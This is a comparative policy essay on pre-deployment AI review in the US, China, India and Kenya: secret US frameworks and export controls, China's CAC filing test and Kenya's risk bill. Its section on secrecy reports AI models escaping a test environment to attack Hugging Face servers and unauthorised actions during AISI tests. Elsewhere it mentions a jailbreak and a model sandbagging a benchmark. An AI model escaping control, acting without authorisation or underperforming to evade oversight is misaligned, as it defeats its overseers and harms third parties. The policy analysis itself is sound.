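In the summer of 2026, American officials began deciding when the most capable AI models could be released to the public, under rules they would not publish. Turkey's building code, by contrast, was public, even though inspectors sometimes ignored it. The American officials had expert help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models, including unreleased ones, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). Tillipman thinks CAISI needs more money and a firmer basis in law, but few governments have anything comparable. Most of the problems with the American review therefore came from officials' discretion, not from a lack of people who could test a model.

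### An order that ruled out a licence

In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The White House responded by drafting an executive order, which President Trump was due to sign in May in front of technology executives. The White House cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly because of phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and others in the industry. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. It cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the original 90 days of testing as mandatory, but Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) had already called the draft scheme voluntary.

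In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told agencies to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

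The 30 days come before the model goes to the trusted partners, not directly before its public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could stay with the government and a few chosen firms indefinitely.

Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under another, the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. On paper, a developer therefore had no licence to apply for and no right to a decision, a reason or an appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for legislators, focuses more on the opposite weakness, that the scheme would miss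 important models if a major developer declined to take part.

The order also moved the most important judgement out of a civilian office. CAISI had tested models under publicly announced agreements with their developers. A week after the signing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models without publishing the results.

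### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit group filed in a lawsuit against four federal agencies. The complaint adds that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

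The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not find a workable way to separate them from other users, so it shut off both models worldwide. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the fullest account of the reasons for the directive. Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. Another private organisation then claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way of getting Fable past its safeguards. According to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence, and no report of an expert evaluation appeared.

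The government first let some trusted partners use Mythos again, without naming them or explaining how it had chosen them. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The intervention changed Fable, which came back with tighter safeguards and now hands more requests to weaker models. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had worked with Anthropic to strengthen its security.

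Outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown was a justified emergency measure or a wrongful refusal. If the jailbreak gave strangers real help with serious attacks, 18 days offline did little harm by comparison. If the jailbreak was minor, or if rival models had the same weakness, the government took a safe product away from customers around the world. EFF, a digital rights group, leans towards the second view, arguing that other models had similar offensive abilities and faced only the voluntary scheme. Nobody can check that comparison without the government's test results.

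### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone, but on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, it gave the model only to a small group of partners. It said it was doing so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that officials approved access case by case.

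On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and the model came out the next day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, treats this as government approval in effect. The phrase "the green light" was Axios's own, and officials had told OpenAI only that a request no longer stood, which is not the same as issuing a permit. But OpenAI had waited 12 days for officials to tell it this, so for OpenAI the practical difference was small.

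Observers had wondered since 12 June whether the government was singling out Anthropic. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from OpenAI's delay that the policy applied to the whole industry. On 21 July, Google announced that the government had received its model 3.5 Flash Cyber ahead of release.

### The framework that nobody published

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Only the benchmark and its threshold were classified, so outsiders expected to read the rest. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials nevertheless told companies they would hold a public event to promote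 the framework.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House had still not released the text on 13 October, and nobody appears to have reported its release since.

The public knows about the framework through people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August or heard about it afterwards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose a national security risk. Neither condition is clearly defined. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security facility, with a log of everyone who used it and limited access for the developer's employees. Officials from several agencies would share the work. Reportedly, the national cyber director and the secretaries of the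 Treasury and Commerce lead jointly, with no single person or department in charge. A developer may therefore have to satisfy several officials without knowing whose objection would be decisive.

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attended the meeting, along with some smaller companies. Reports differ on how much the largest developers already knew. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the morning of the meeting that even they had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the draft was much less specific than the final text.

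Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of these conversations. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, sees a commercial benefit for the companies that took part. A developer that has read the rules can plan its testing and launch dates around them, while a newcomer has to guess. Stigler would have expected established firms to gain from rules they helped write, though an agency also has an ordinary reason to consult the companies whose models it is about to test.

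### Why open-weight models were exempt

Officials told the companies that the review would not cover open-weight models. Axios reports that the framework explicitly bars its use to restrict such models after release. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). That meeting may have influenced the exemption, but the government had other reasons for it. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and an American agency can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba submit to a voluntary review. Open models have also generally been less capable than the best closed ones.

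The exemption still keeps the releases that are hardest to reverse out of the review, since a developer can't withdraw published weights as Anthropic withdrew its models in June. If open models become as capable as the closed ones under review, the exemption will let developers and customers avoid the review, as the duty-free zones let Philippine importers avoid inspection.

Developers of open models disagree about whether they gained from the review. Some expect to catch up faster because they have fewer obligations. Others fear that cautious customers will prefer a closed model that the government has examined, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Some weren't sure whether they could choose to submit a model.

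### How a voluntary scheme came to bind

Trump's order gave officials no power to block a release, but they already had other powers that could hurt a developer. They had used their power as a customer earlier in the year, and they used export controls in June.

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February over its refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work. Congress had designed that power to keep foreign adversaries out of military systems, and the Daily Herald reports that this was its first known use against an American company. Trump also said he would order federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic's groundbreaking lawsuit challenges the government's power to punish AI safety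 decisions* reports that Anthropic alleges the department also threatened to use a wartime production law to make it hand over Claude. By late June a court had temporarily blocked both the label and the ban.

Other developers could see from these events what refusing the government might cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model will earn $10 million a day. Agreeing to a two-week delay costs the developer $140 million. If it refuses, officials might force the model offline for 60 days, at a cost of $600 million, and cancel federal business worth another $200 million. The developer does better to accept the delay if it thinks the chance of that response is above 17.5% (140/800). Before 12 June, developers had little reason to think the chance was so high. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, after seeing a rival lose two models in an afternoon.

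The government therefore had to use export controls on only one company to make all of them more likely to agree to its requests. The pressure to agree is the same whether or not a developer's model is dangerous. A company would give in to an unreasonable request for the same reason as a sensible one, and either way it would appear to have volunteered.

Federal purchasing could make the scheme binding even without threats. Tillipman explains that an agency can require suppliers to have taken part in the review, or give extra points to bidders that have. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, a programme for checking the security of cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition of selling to them, and later became law. Contractors also pass their obligations on to their suppliers, so a developer that never deals with the government could face the requirement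 through a customer that does. Tillipman was describing in June what could happen, and there is no public evidence yet that agencies have made the new review a condition of buying AI.

Companies also had positive reasons to cooperate. Altman said that Trump's order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic praised it too. A company that takes part in a voluntary scheme helps write its terms and gains an argument against a stricter law. Just Security's critique adds that large firms may prefer official discretion to a statute as long as they are confident of their access to the officials.

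### Documented conduct and feared abuse

Cato and the Center for American Progress disagree about most regulation, but they make nearly the same complaint about the 2026 review. Both say that developers do not know what would make a model too dangerous to release, that the government does not have to explain its decisions, and that companies cannot appeal. Cato opposes any system that requires AI developers to get approval before release, yet it calls the review worse in some ways than a formal licence, because an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration has to follow a known procedure and give technical grounds. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily.

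Both also fear that the White House will reward friends and punish critics. The evidence for their various concerns differs a great deal.

| Conduct | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The government forced two Anthropic models offline at short notice | Well documented, though the figure of 90 minutes comes from Protect Democracy |
| The government asked OpenAI to limit a release | OpenAI and Altman said so publicly |
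| Officials showed the rules to some companies and withheld them from everyone else | Several news reports, and a White House official defended the secrecy |
| Officials approved the early users of GPT-5.6 one by one | Reported by 高; OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' names |
| The June controls were retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department | Suspected because of the earlier dispute; no direct evidence of the motive |
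| The White House gives one political party early access to a model, or favours a developer in which the president's family has invested | Hypothetical examples from the Center for American Progress |

None of these critics identifies a developer that paid for a clearance. The different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI also has an innocent explanation. Anthropic's models were already in use when the alleged jailbreak became known, so officials needed an order to withdraw them. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so a request was enough.

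But the design would make a corrupt clearance very hard to detect. The law in Delhi required a road test, so researchers could show that licence holders had skipped it. An official who clears an AI model as a favour breaks no published rule, and there are too few models for a pattern of bias to show. This makes *p* low in the earlier formula for a corrupt deal.

Americans know as much as they do about the review because OpenAI and Anthropic spoke publicly, officials talked to reporters, and courts were willing to hear challenges. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the participants and the terms they had accepted, but not for the classified benchmark. A government elsewhere could easily copy the American arrangement, since it needs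 only a polite request and some unrelated power that companies fear. If that country's courts are slow and its press is timid, the public might never learn of the request.

### What the secrecy protects

The administration had good reason to worry about cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. The British government's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests that month, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by a version of GPT-5.6. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen less of this behaviour.

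These incidents make the government's concern look reasonable, although they became public after the June controls and so can't have prompted them. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for a release licence, because OpenAI hadn't yet released the models that carried it out. The reported limits on employees' access would have helped only if the attack had happened during the 30-day review.

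Informal review is also fast. The government's restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13. A drug regulator would struggle to finish a review in either period. Officials facing a new kind of threat may also need to change their tests every few weeks, which is harder when the tests are set by a published regulation.

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the tests themselves. Tillipman, who criticises the scheme in other respects, expects developers to game the benchmark almost immediately if they can see its questions and scoring. A developer could train a model to do badly on those questions so that it looked less dangerous than it was. The exact threshold may deserve protection too, because a developer that knew it could aim just below it, as Philippine importers did with the inspection limit.

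None of this applies to the procedure, since knowing which official decides, how long the decision may take, or where to appeal doesn't help a developer cheat on a hacking test. A government could also give a developer its reasons in confidence and let a judge read the classified evidence. Twenty-eight groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Public Citizen, made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September, sent by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts of the framework, but asked it to publish the standards, structure and requirements. The White House official who refused to "broadcast" the framework had given no security reason for withholding those.

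### Bills in Congress

In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards and legal authority, which agencies decide, and how a company can challenge them. They warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without notice (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the unpredictability did some harm but that customers chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt.

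Several proposals in Congress would put parts of the review into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian-led body. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, argues that a civilian agency "can be seen and questioned", unlike the national security agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act is another early attempt to define the government's powers over dangerous models. Both bills were new in August. Representative Nate Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models based on what they can do, according to the commentary *The Once and Future Fable 5*. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes security testing of frontier models, was only a discussion draft in July. Congress was still considering how to regulate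 frontier AI when the 28 groups wrote in September.

The developers want different laws. 高 reports that OpenAI favours a single national standard that would replace state rules. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and would let the government block a high-risk model, but it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google proposes an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the government, to check voluntary audits.

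A statute could supply a published standard, reasons for decisions and a right of appeal, all of which the present review lacks. It would not by itself remove the export control and purchasing powers that made the voluntary scheme binding in practice. Officials could still use those powers to pressure a developer that had passed even a careful licensing review. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, whichever law it uses.

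## China's registration of generative AI services

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed China's national filing process, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration (CAC), China's internet regulator and censor, must clear public chatbots before they launch. China has published a test with numerical pass marks, whereas the American officials who reviewed frontier models in summer 2026 kept their criteria secret. But the test deals mainly with forbidden content, and outsiders can see very little of how officials apply it.

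### A filing that works as a licence

CAC and six other government bodies issued the scheme's main rules in July 2023. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

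In March 2022, the duty to file algorithms first applied to services that recommend news, videos or products and could sway public opinion. In January 2023, China extended it to makers of synthetic text, voices and images and to their technology suppliers, as the law firm Han Kun explains. A draft of the 2023 Measures would have required an assessment of every generative service offered to the public, but the final text narrowed this to services that could influence public opinion, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The Measures don't define that influence. An open-ended chatbot clearly qualifies, but officials have to decide whether something like a homework helper does.

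China's "filing" for generative AI services is in effect a pre-deployment licence, though the word suggests that a developer only informs the government. A chatbot has to pass a test before it goes public, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules and have foreign ones blocked. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple added a page to its app store system where developers can declare that their generative AI apps comply with Chinese rules.

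### Who files and who is exempt

A developer with its own model applies to its local cyberspace office. Officials there put questions to the model and review its training data and safety procedures, according to NBC Chicago. CAC's national office then completes the filing. If an app only calls an already filed model through an API, the local office can register it without the national office. The app must display the model's name and filing number.

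The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registered Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones, in July 2026, as Sellers reports in *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China* (2026). Apple will reportedly offer the features with two Chinese partners, Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, 2026).

The Measures exempt companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. China's scheme therefore covers only the last of the three stages that Smith thought a government could license. A developer can train a dangerous model, use it internally or sell it abroad without filing anything under these rules.

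It is less clear whether the Measures cover open-weight models. They define a provider as someone who offers a service, including through a programmable interface, and do not mention publishing weights. A developer that posts its weights online without running a chatbot could argue that it provides no service. This matters a good deal in China, where developers publish the weights of some of their best models.

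### The 31 risks and the pass marks

The current test comes from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by a Georgetown University research centre, lists 31 risks that a model's answers must avoid. Eight concern "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, harming the national image, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

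| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video, where used | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks, both times |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
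| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The tester draws questions from a bank of at least 2,000, though TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* describes the exam itself as having 2,000 questions.

The last row guards against models that decline every risky question, which would produce almost no forbidden content but would also be useless. The bank of questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

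The 90% mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can do very badly on a few of them and still pass. Each of the first 17 risks must have at least 50 questions, or 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. A model that failed every question on three of these risks and answered the rest safely would score about 92.5%. That may be tolerable if the failures are occasional rudeness, but it would be a poor rule for weapons, where one useful answer could do great harm.

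The developer writes the questions and must update its question banks at least monthly. It must also update a separate library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords every week. The standard applies to the developer and is also a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so officials may test the model with their own questions. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a July 2024 Financial Times report in which an employee of a Hangzhou AI company described a CAC team coming to the office and running the audit in a conference room.

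### What the numbers leave to officials

The standard fixes the sample sizes and pass marks, but someone still has to judge whether each answer is acceptable. If a model gives 905 acceptable answers out of 1,000 and an official decides that six of them harm the national image, the count falls to 899 and the model fails. "False and harmful information" is nearly as open to interpretation as harm to the national image, and the list of political risks ends with any other content that the law prohibits.

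Officials also decide which services count as able to influence public opinion. In its introduction, CSET doubts how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard. Developers must assess a model again after an "important" update, but no numerical threshold defines "important", so a developer can avoid a new assessment by calling the update minor.

The Hangzhou company failed its first attempt. "The reason wasn't very clear", the employee said, so the company asked other firms what they had done and adjusted its model by guesswork. It passed the second time, after a process that "took months". This happened before the current standard took effect, although CAC was already using an earlier technical document with similar rules. Developers may now get clearer reasons, but the 2023 Measures do not require officials to give any. The Measures also set no deadline for decisions and provide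 no appeal procedure.

That employee's account is also the best public evidence of how long a filing takes. Apple's users in China waited a long time for Apple Intelligence, but Apple also had to settle on partners, so the wait is weak evidence of the regulator's speed.

### Faster registration in 2026

CAC publishes new totals every two months. The table's 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). For 2026, the January and February figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and those for March and April come from its next notice. The May and June figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and those for July and August from its *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The figures for the last two months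 come from CAC itself.

| Period | New national filings | Total filings | New local app registrations | Total app registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

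In ten months of 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completed more filings than in all of 2025. By the autumn it was completing three or four each working day. Local registrations grew faster, reaching nearly five times their level at the start of the year, although the Chinese New Year holiday probably lowered that starting level.

The increase could mean that more developers applied, that officials worked faster or that they checked less. The totals don't show which, because they cover only services that completed the process. CAC's notices do not give the number of applicants who failed, gave up or are still waiting, so outsiders can't estimate either of a licence's two errors. Speed alone doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the files, as with the quick construction permits in Malaysia and Sudan.

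### Forbidden answers and dangerous abilities

The political screening affects what the public can read. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), describes a test of three of China's main chatbots. None gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, registered models probably combine training in approved values with keyword filters.

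Some of the screening protects users in ways that most governments would welcome. The Journal reported that researchers outside China found Chinese chatbots safer on some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. The researchers compared chatbots from different countries, so the filing test may not be the cause, but the results are consistent with the test working.

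The standard's 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or an AI system escaping human control. A question about making a bomb might fall under terrorism or endangering health, but the tester would learn only whether the model gave a harmful answer to that question. To find out whether the model could break into a server, testers would have to give it tools and hours to try, and the standard's model test does not include this. The standard tells developers to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, but leaves the method to them.

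Chinese officials know about these dangers. In September, Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the regulator had flagged biological risks and loss of control. The same month, the newsletter covered a new version of the safety framework from TC260, the committee behind the filing standard. The newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a standards body's 90-page report on AI agents, which lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. If such standards led to tests of what a model can do, CAC could impose them on public services through the existing filing system, but the tests would still miss models that developers use only internally.

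So far the licence has expanded to AI companions instead. New rules require a security assessment when a companion service launches, after major technical changes, or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to a University of Cologne commentary. CAC recorded its first filing of a service with human-like interaction in September or October.

### Coaches, provinces and large firms

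A small industry of agencies helps companies get their chatbots through the test. TelecomLive, summarising the Wall Street Journal, compares the agencies to test-preparation services and says they train chatbots to meet the requirements. Its headline says that they help companies "bypass" the test, but the text describes coaching. The clients of Delhi's driving agents skipped the driving test, whereas coaching changes a chatbot, at least in how it answers questions like those in the test.

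Neither TelecomLive nor Language Log, which also mentions groups that help companies through the process, reports a payment to an official. This is weak evidence that nobody pays bribes, because an agency that both coached developers and bribed officials could charge a single fee, and the client might not know where the money went. With or without a bribe, the file would show a score above 90% on questions the developer had written.

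Filings are concentrated in the capital. Beijing had 257 by mid-July, according to Qianlong's *北京市新增1款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), and 296 by 24 August, about 27% of the national total, according to Jiemian's *北京市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Beijing also had 147 app registrations in January, while Guangdong, the southern province that includes the technology centre of Shenzhen, had only 47 in April. Many AI companies are based in Beijing, so these figures don't show that its officials are more lenient. Testing that would require knowing how many applications each office received.

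Local governments have a motive to be lenient. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's count of registrations as an achievement. The national office can restrain a province that wants to raise its count by registering new models, but the local office decides alone on apps, and a company could set up a subsidiary wherever registration is easiest. Shleifer and Vishny's reasoning implies that this choice of location limits extortion but makes collusion easier.

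Large companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, were among the roughly 40 organisations that drafted the standard for the test, alongside universities and state institutes. Maintaining a bank of thousands of questions with monthly updates is a small expense for Alibaba and a larger one for a start-up, which may be one reason why the agencies have customers. But CAC put at least two of the drafters, Alibaba and 01.AI, through the review in 2024. The standard is also public, so newcomers can read the same rules.

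### Training to the test

Published numbers have let CAC handle hundreds of applications a year. They should also limit extortion, since a developer can run the test before applying and know roughly whether it deserves to pass. It can't be sure, because the official may mark more strictly or ask different questions.

The test is weak because the developer largely writes it and can prepare the model for it. Chinese developers choose their questions much as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and its rules for the model test do not require fresh questions for the final score. A model trained this way may have learned to be safe in general or only to recognise familiar wording.

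A similar remedy is available. CAC's national office could test a random sample of the models that local offices had passed, using its own secret questions. If one office's models did much worse on these than on their original questions, CAC would know where to look for careless or corrupt officials. CAC has enough cases to make such comparisons, as the customs port in Toamasina did.

CAC may already do something like this without announcing it, but outsiders would have no way to know. The agency is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and China's courts and newspapers answer to the party too. A developer extorted by an official would have to complain to the same agency that decides on its next model. A journalist who heard about it would have to publish on an internet that CAC censors. Researchers in Delhi and Madagascar could document corruption because someone let them recruit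 applicants or read the files, but a Chinese researcher would need CAC's permission to do the same.

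## AI permission rules in India and Kenya

China can make AI developers file with its regulator because most of them are Chinese, and foreign ones like Apple want access to its customers. India and Kenya import most of their frontier AI, so they have less to bargain with. In March 2024 the Indian government told companies to get permission before offering unreliable models, then dropped the demand two weeks later. In 2026 a Kenyan senator proposed a national AI regulator, and a Senate committee rejected the bill. Neither country has run a licensing office for AI, so there are no approvals or refusals to examine, only what the Indian demand and the Kenyan bill asked for and why they failed.

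### India's two-week permission rule

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering users any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model, and to label the output as possibly wrong. It also told them not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections, and gave them 15 days to report what they had done. A general election was weeks away, and Google's chatbot Gemini had recently angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

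The ministry did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable". Developers keep testing their models after release, and every chatbot sometimes invents facts, so officials could have applied the rule to every chatbot or only to those they disliked. The advisory also gave no criteria or deadline for decisions. Officials would have had almost complete discretion, and a developer that wanted to comply could not have known what to submit.

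The advisory's legal basis was also doubtful. The ministry relied on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules made under it in 2021, which shield platforms from liability for what their users post if the platforms take reasonable care. Neither provides for licensing software, and a company whose own model writes the answers may not count as a platform for other people's content. The advisory was not a law, but the ministry warned of penalties under the Act. A company with staff and customers in India might have asked for permission anyway, which would have made the advisory a de facto licensing requirement.

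Start-up founders and investors objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India, and other critics saw it as a return to the old industrial licences. On 4 March the junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on social media that only large platforms needed permission and that start-ups were exempt. He described the process as insurance for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. The advisory itself contained no exemption for start-ups, so they could rely only on his post.

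On 15 March, just before the compliance reports were due, the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and kept the labels.

India has since regulated AI mostly after release. The ministry's India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for now. They rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments, and propose that a group of ministries and regulators coordinate policy with advice from a safety institute. In February 2026 the ministry amended its internet rules to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and to give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order.

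The guidelines were still a reference point in November 2026, when Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) promised in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* to align their proposals with them. Balaraman Ravindran had chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines, so he is not a neutral judge of them. The white paper recommends that India choose the smallest model that can do each job, partly because smaller systems are often easier to govern. It also argues that if new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow, the models should be tested and audited at each step up in scale. An imported model is scaled up in a foreign data centre, so Indian officials first see it when it is finished.

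### What the Kenyan bill required

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by nominated senator Karen Nyamu, appeared on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April. According to Parliament of Kenya's digest of the bill, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), it would have created an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The Public Service Commission would interview candidates for Commissioner and send the president three names, and Parliament would have to approve his choice. The Commissioner would serve a five-year term, renewable once. The president could dismiss the Commissioner on grounds including misconduct and incompetence if the technology minister recommended it after an investigation.

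The Commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. The law would ban those that pose an unacceptable risk. The high-risk level would cover systems used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration, which together make up a large part of the economy. The table shows the main duties and the maximum penalties a court could impose. Five million Kenyan shillings is roughly $39,000.

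| Duty | Who carries it out | Maximum penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Keep systems with unacceptable risk out of use | Developer or user organisation | 5 million shillings and two years in prison |
| Assess a high-risk system before deploying it, and reduce the risks | Developer or user organisation | 5 million shillings and two years |
| Assess the effect on jobs | Developer or user organisation | 5 million shillings and two years |
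| Tell people how the system works and how automated it is | Developer or user organisation | 1 million shillings and six months |
| Give the Commissioner's office true information and required reports | Anyone dealing with the office | 1 million shillings and six months |

None of the bill's clauses required approval before an AI system was released. According to the law firm Oraro's clause-by-clause account, the developer or the organisation using the system would do its own assessment. The Commissioner would review assessments for systems used in the public sector, but the bill didn't require anyone to wait for the result. The bill provided for a public register of high-risk systems, and news reports said that the Commissioner could register AI systems, but registration was not a condition of release. The nearest thing to a permit was admission to a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial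 that the Commissioner could approve.

The regulations might still have led to a licence. The bill let the minister set fees and prescribe the forms, processes and timelines for assessments and audits. For example, a minister could try, without another vote on the bill, to require developers to file their assessments and wait 60 days for a reply, which would come close to a licence.

The office would do most of its checking after release. It could inspect premises after reasonable notice, demand records, audit systems and impose administrative fines, whose size the bill left to regulations. Directors who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty. But skipping the risk assessment could cost a developer five times as much as giving the office false information, so a developer with a dangerous system had reason to file a reassuring report. The bill did not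 require the kind of repeat tests that had exposed false reports in Gujarat.

### Staff, money and foreign developers

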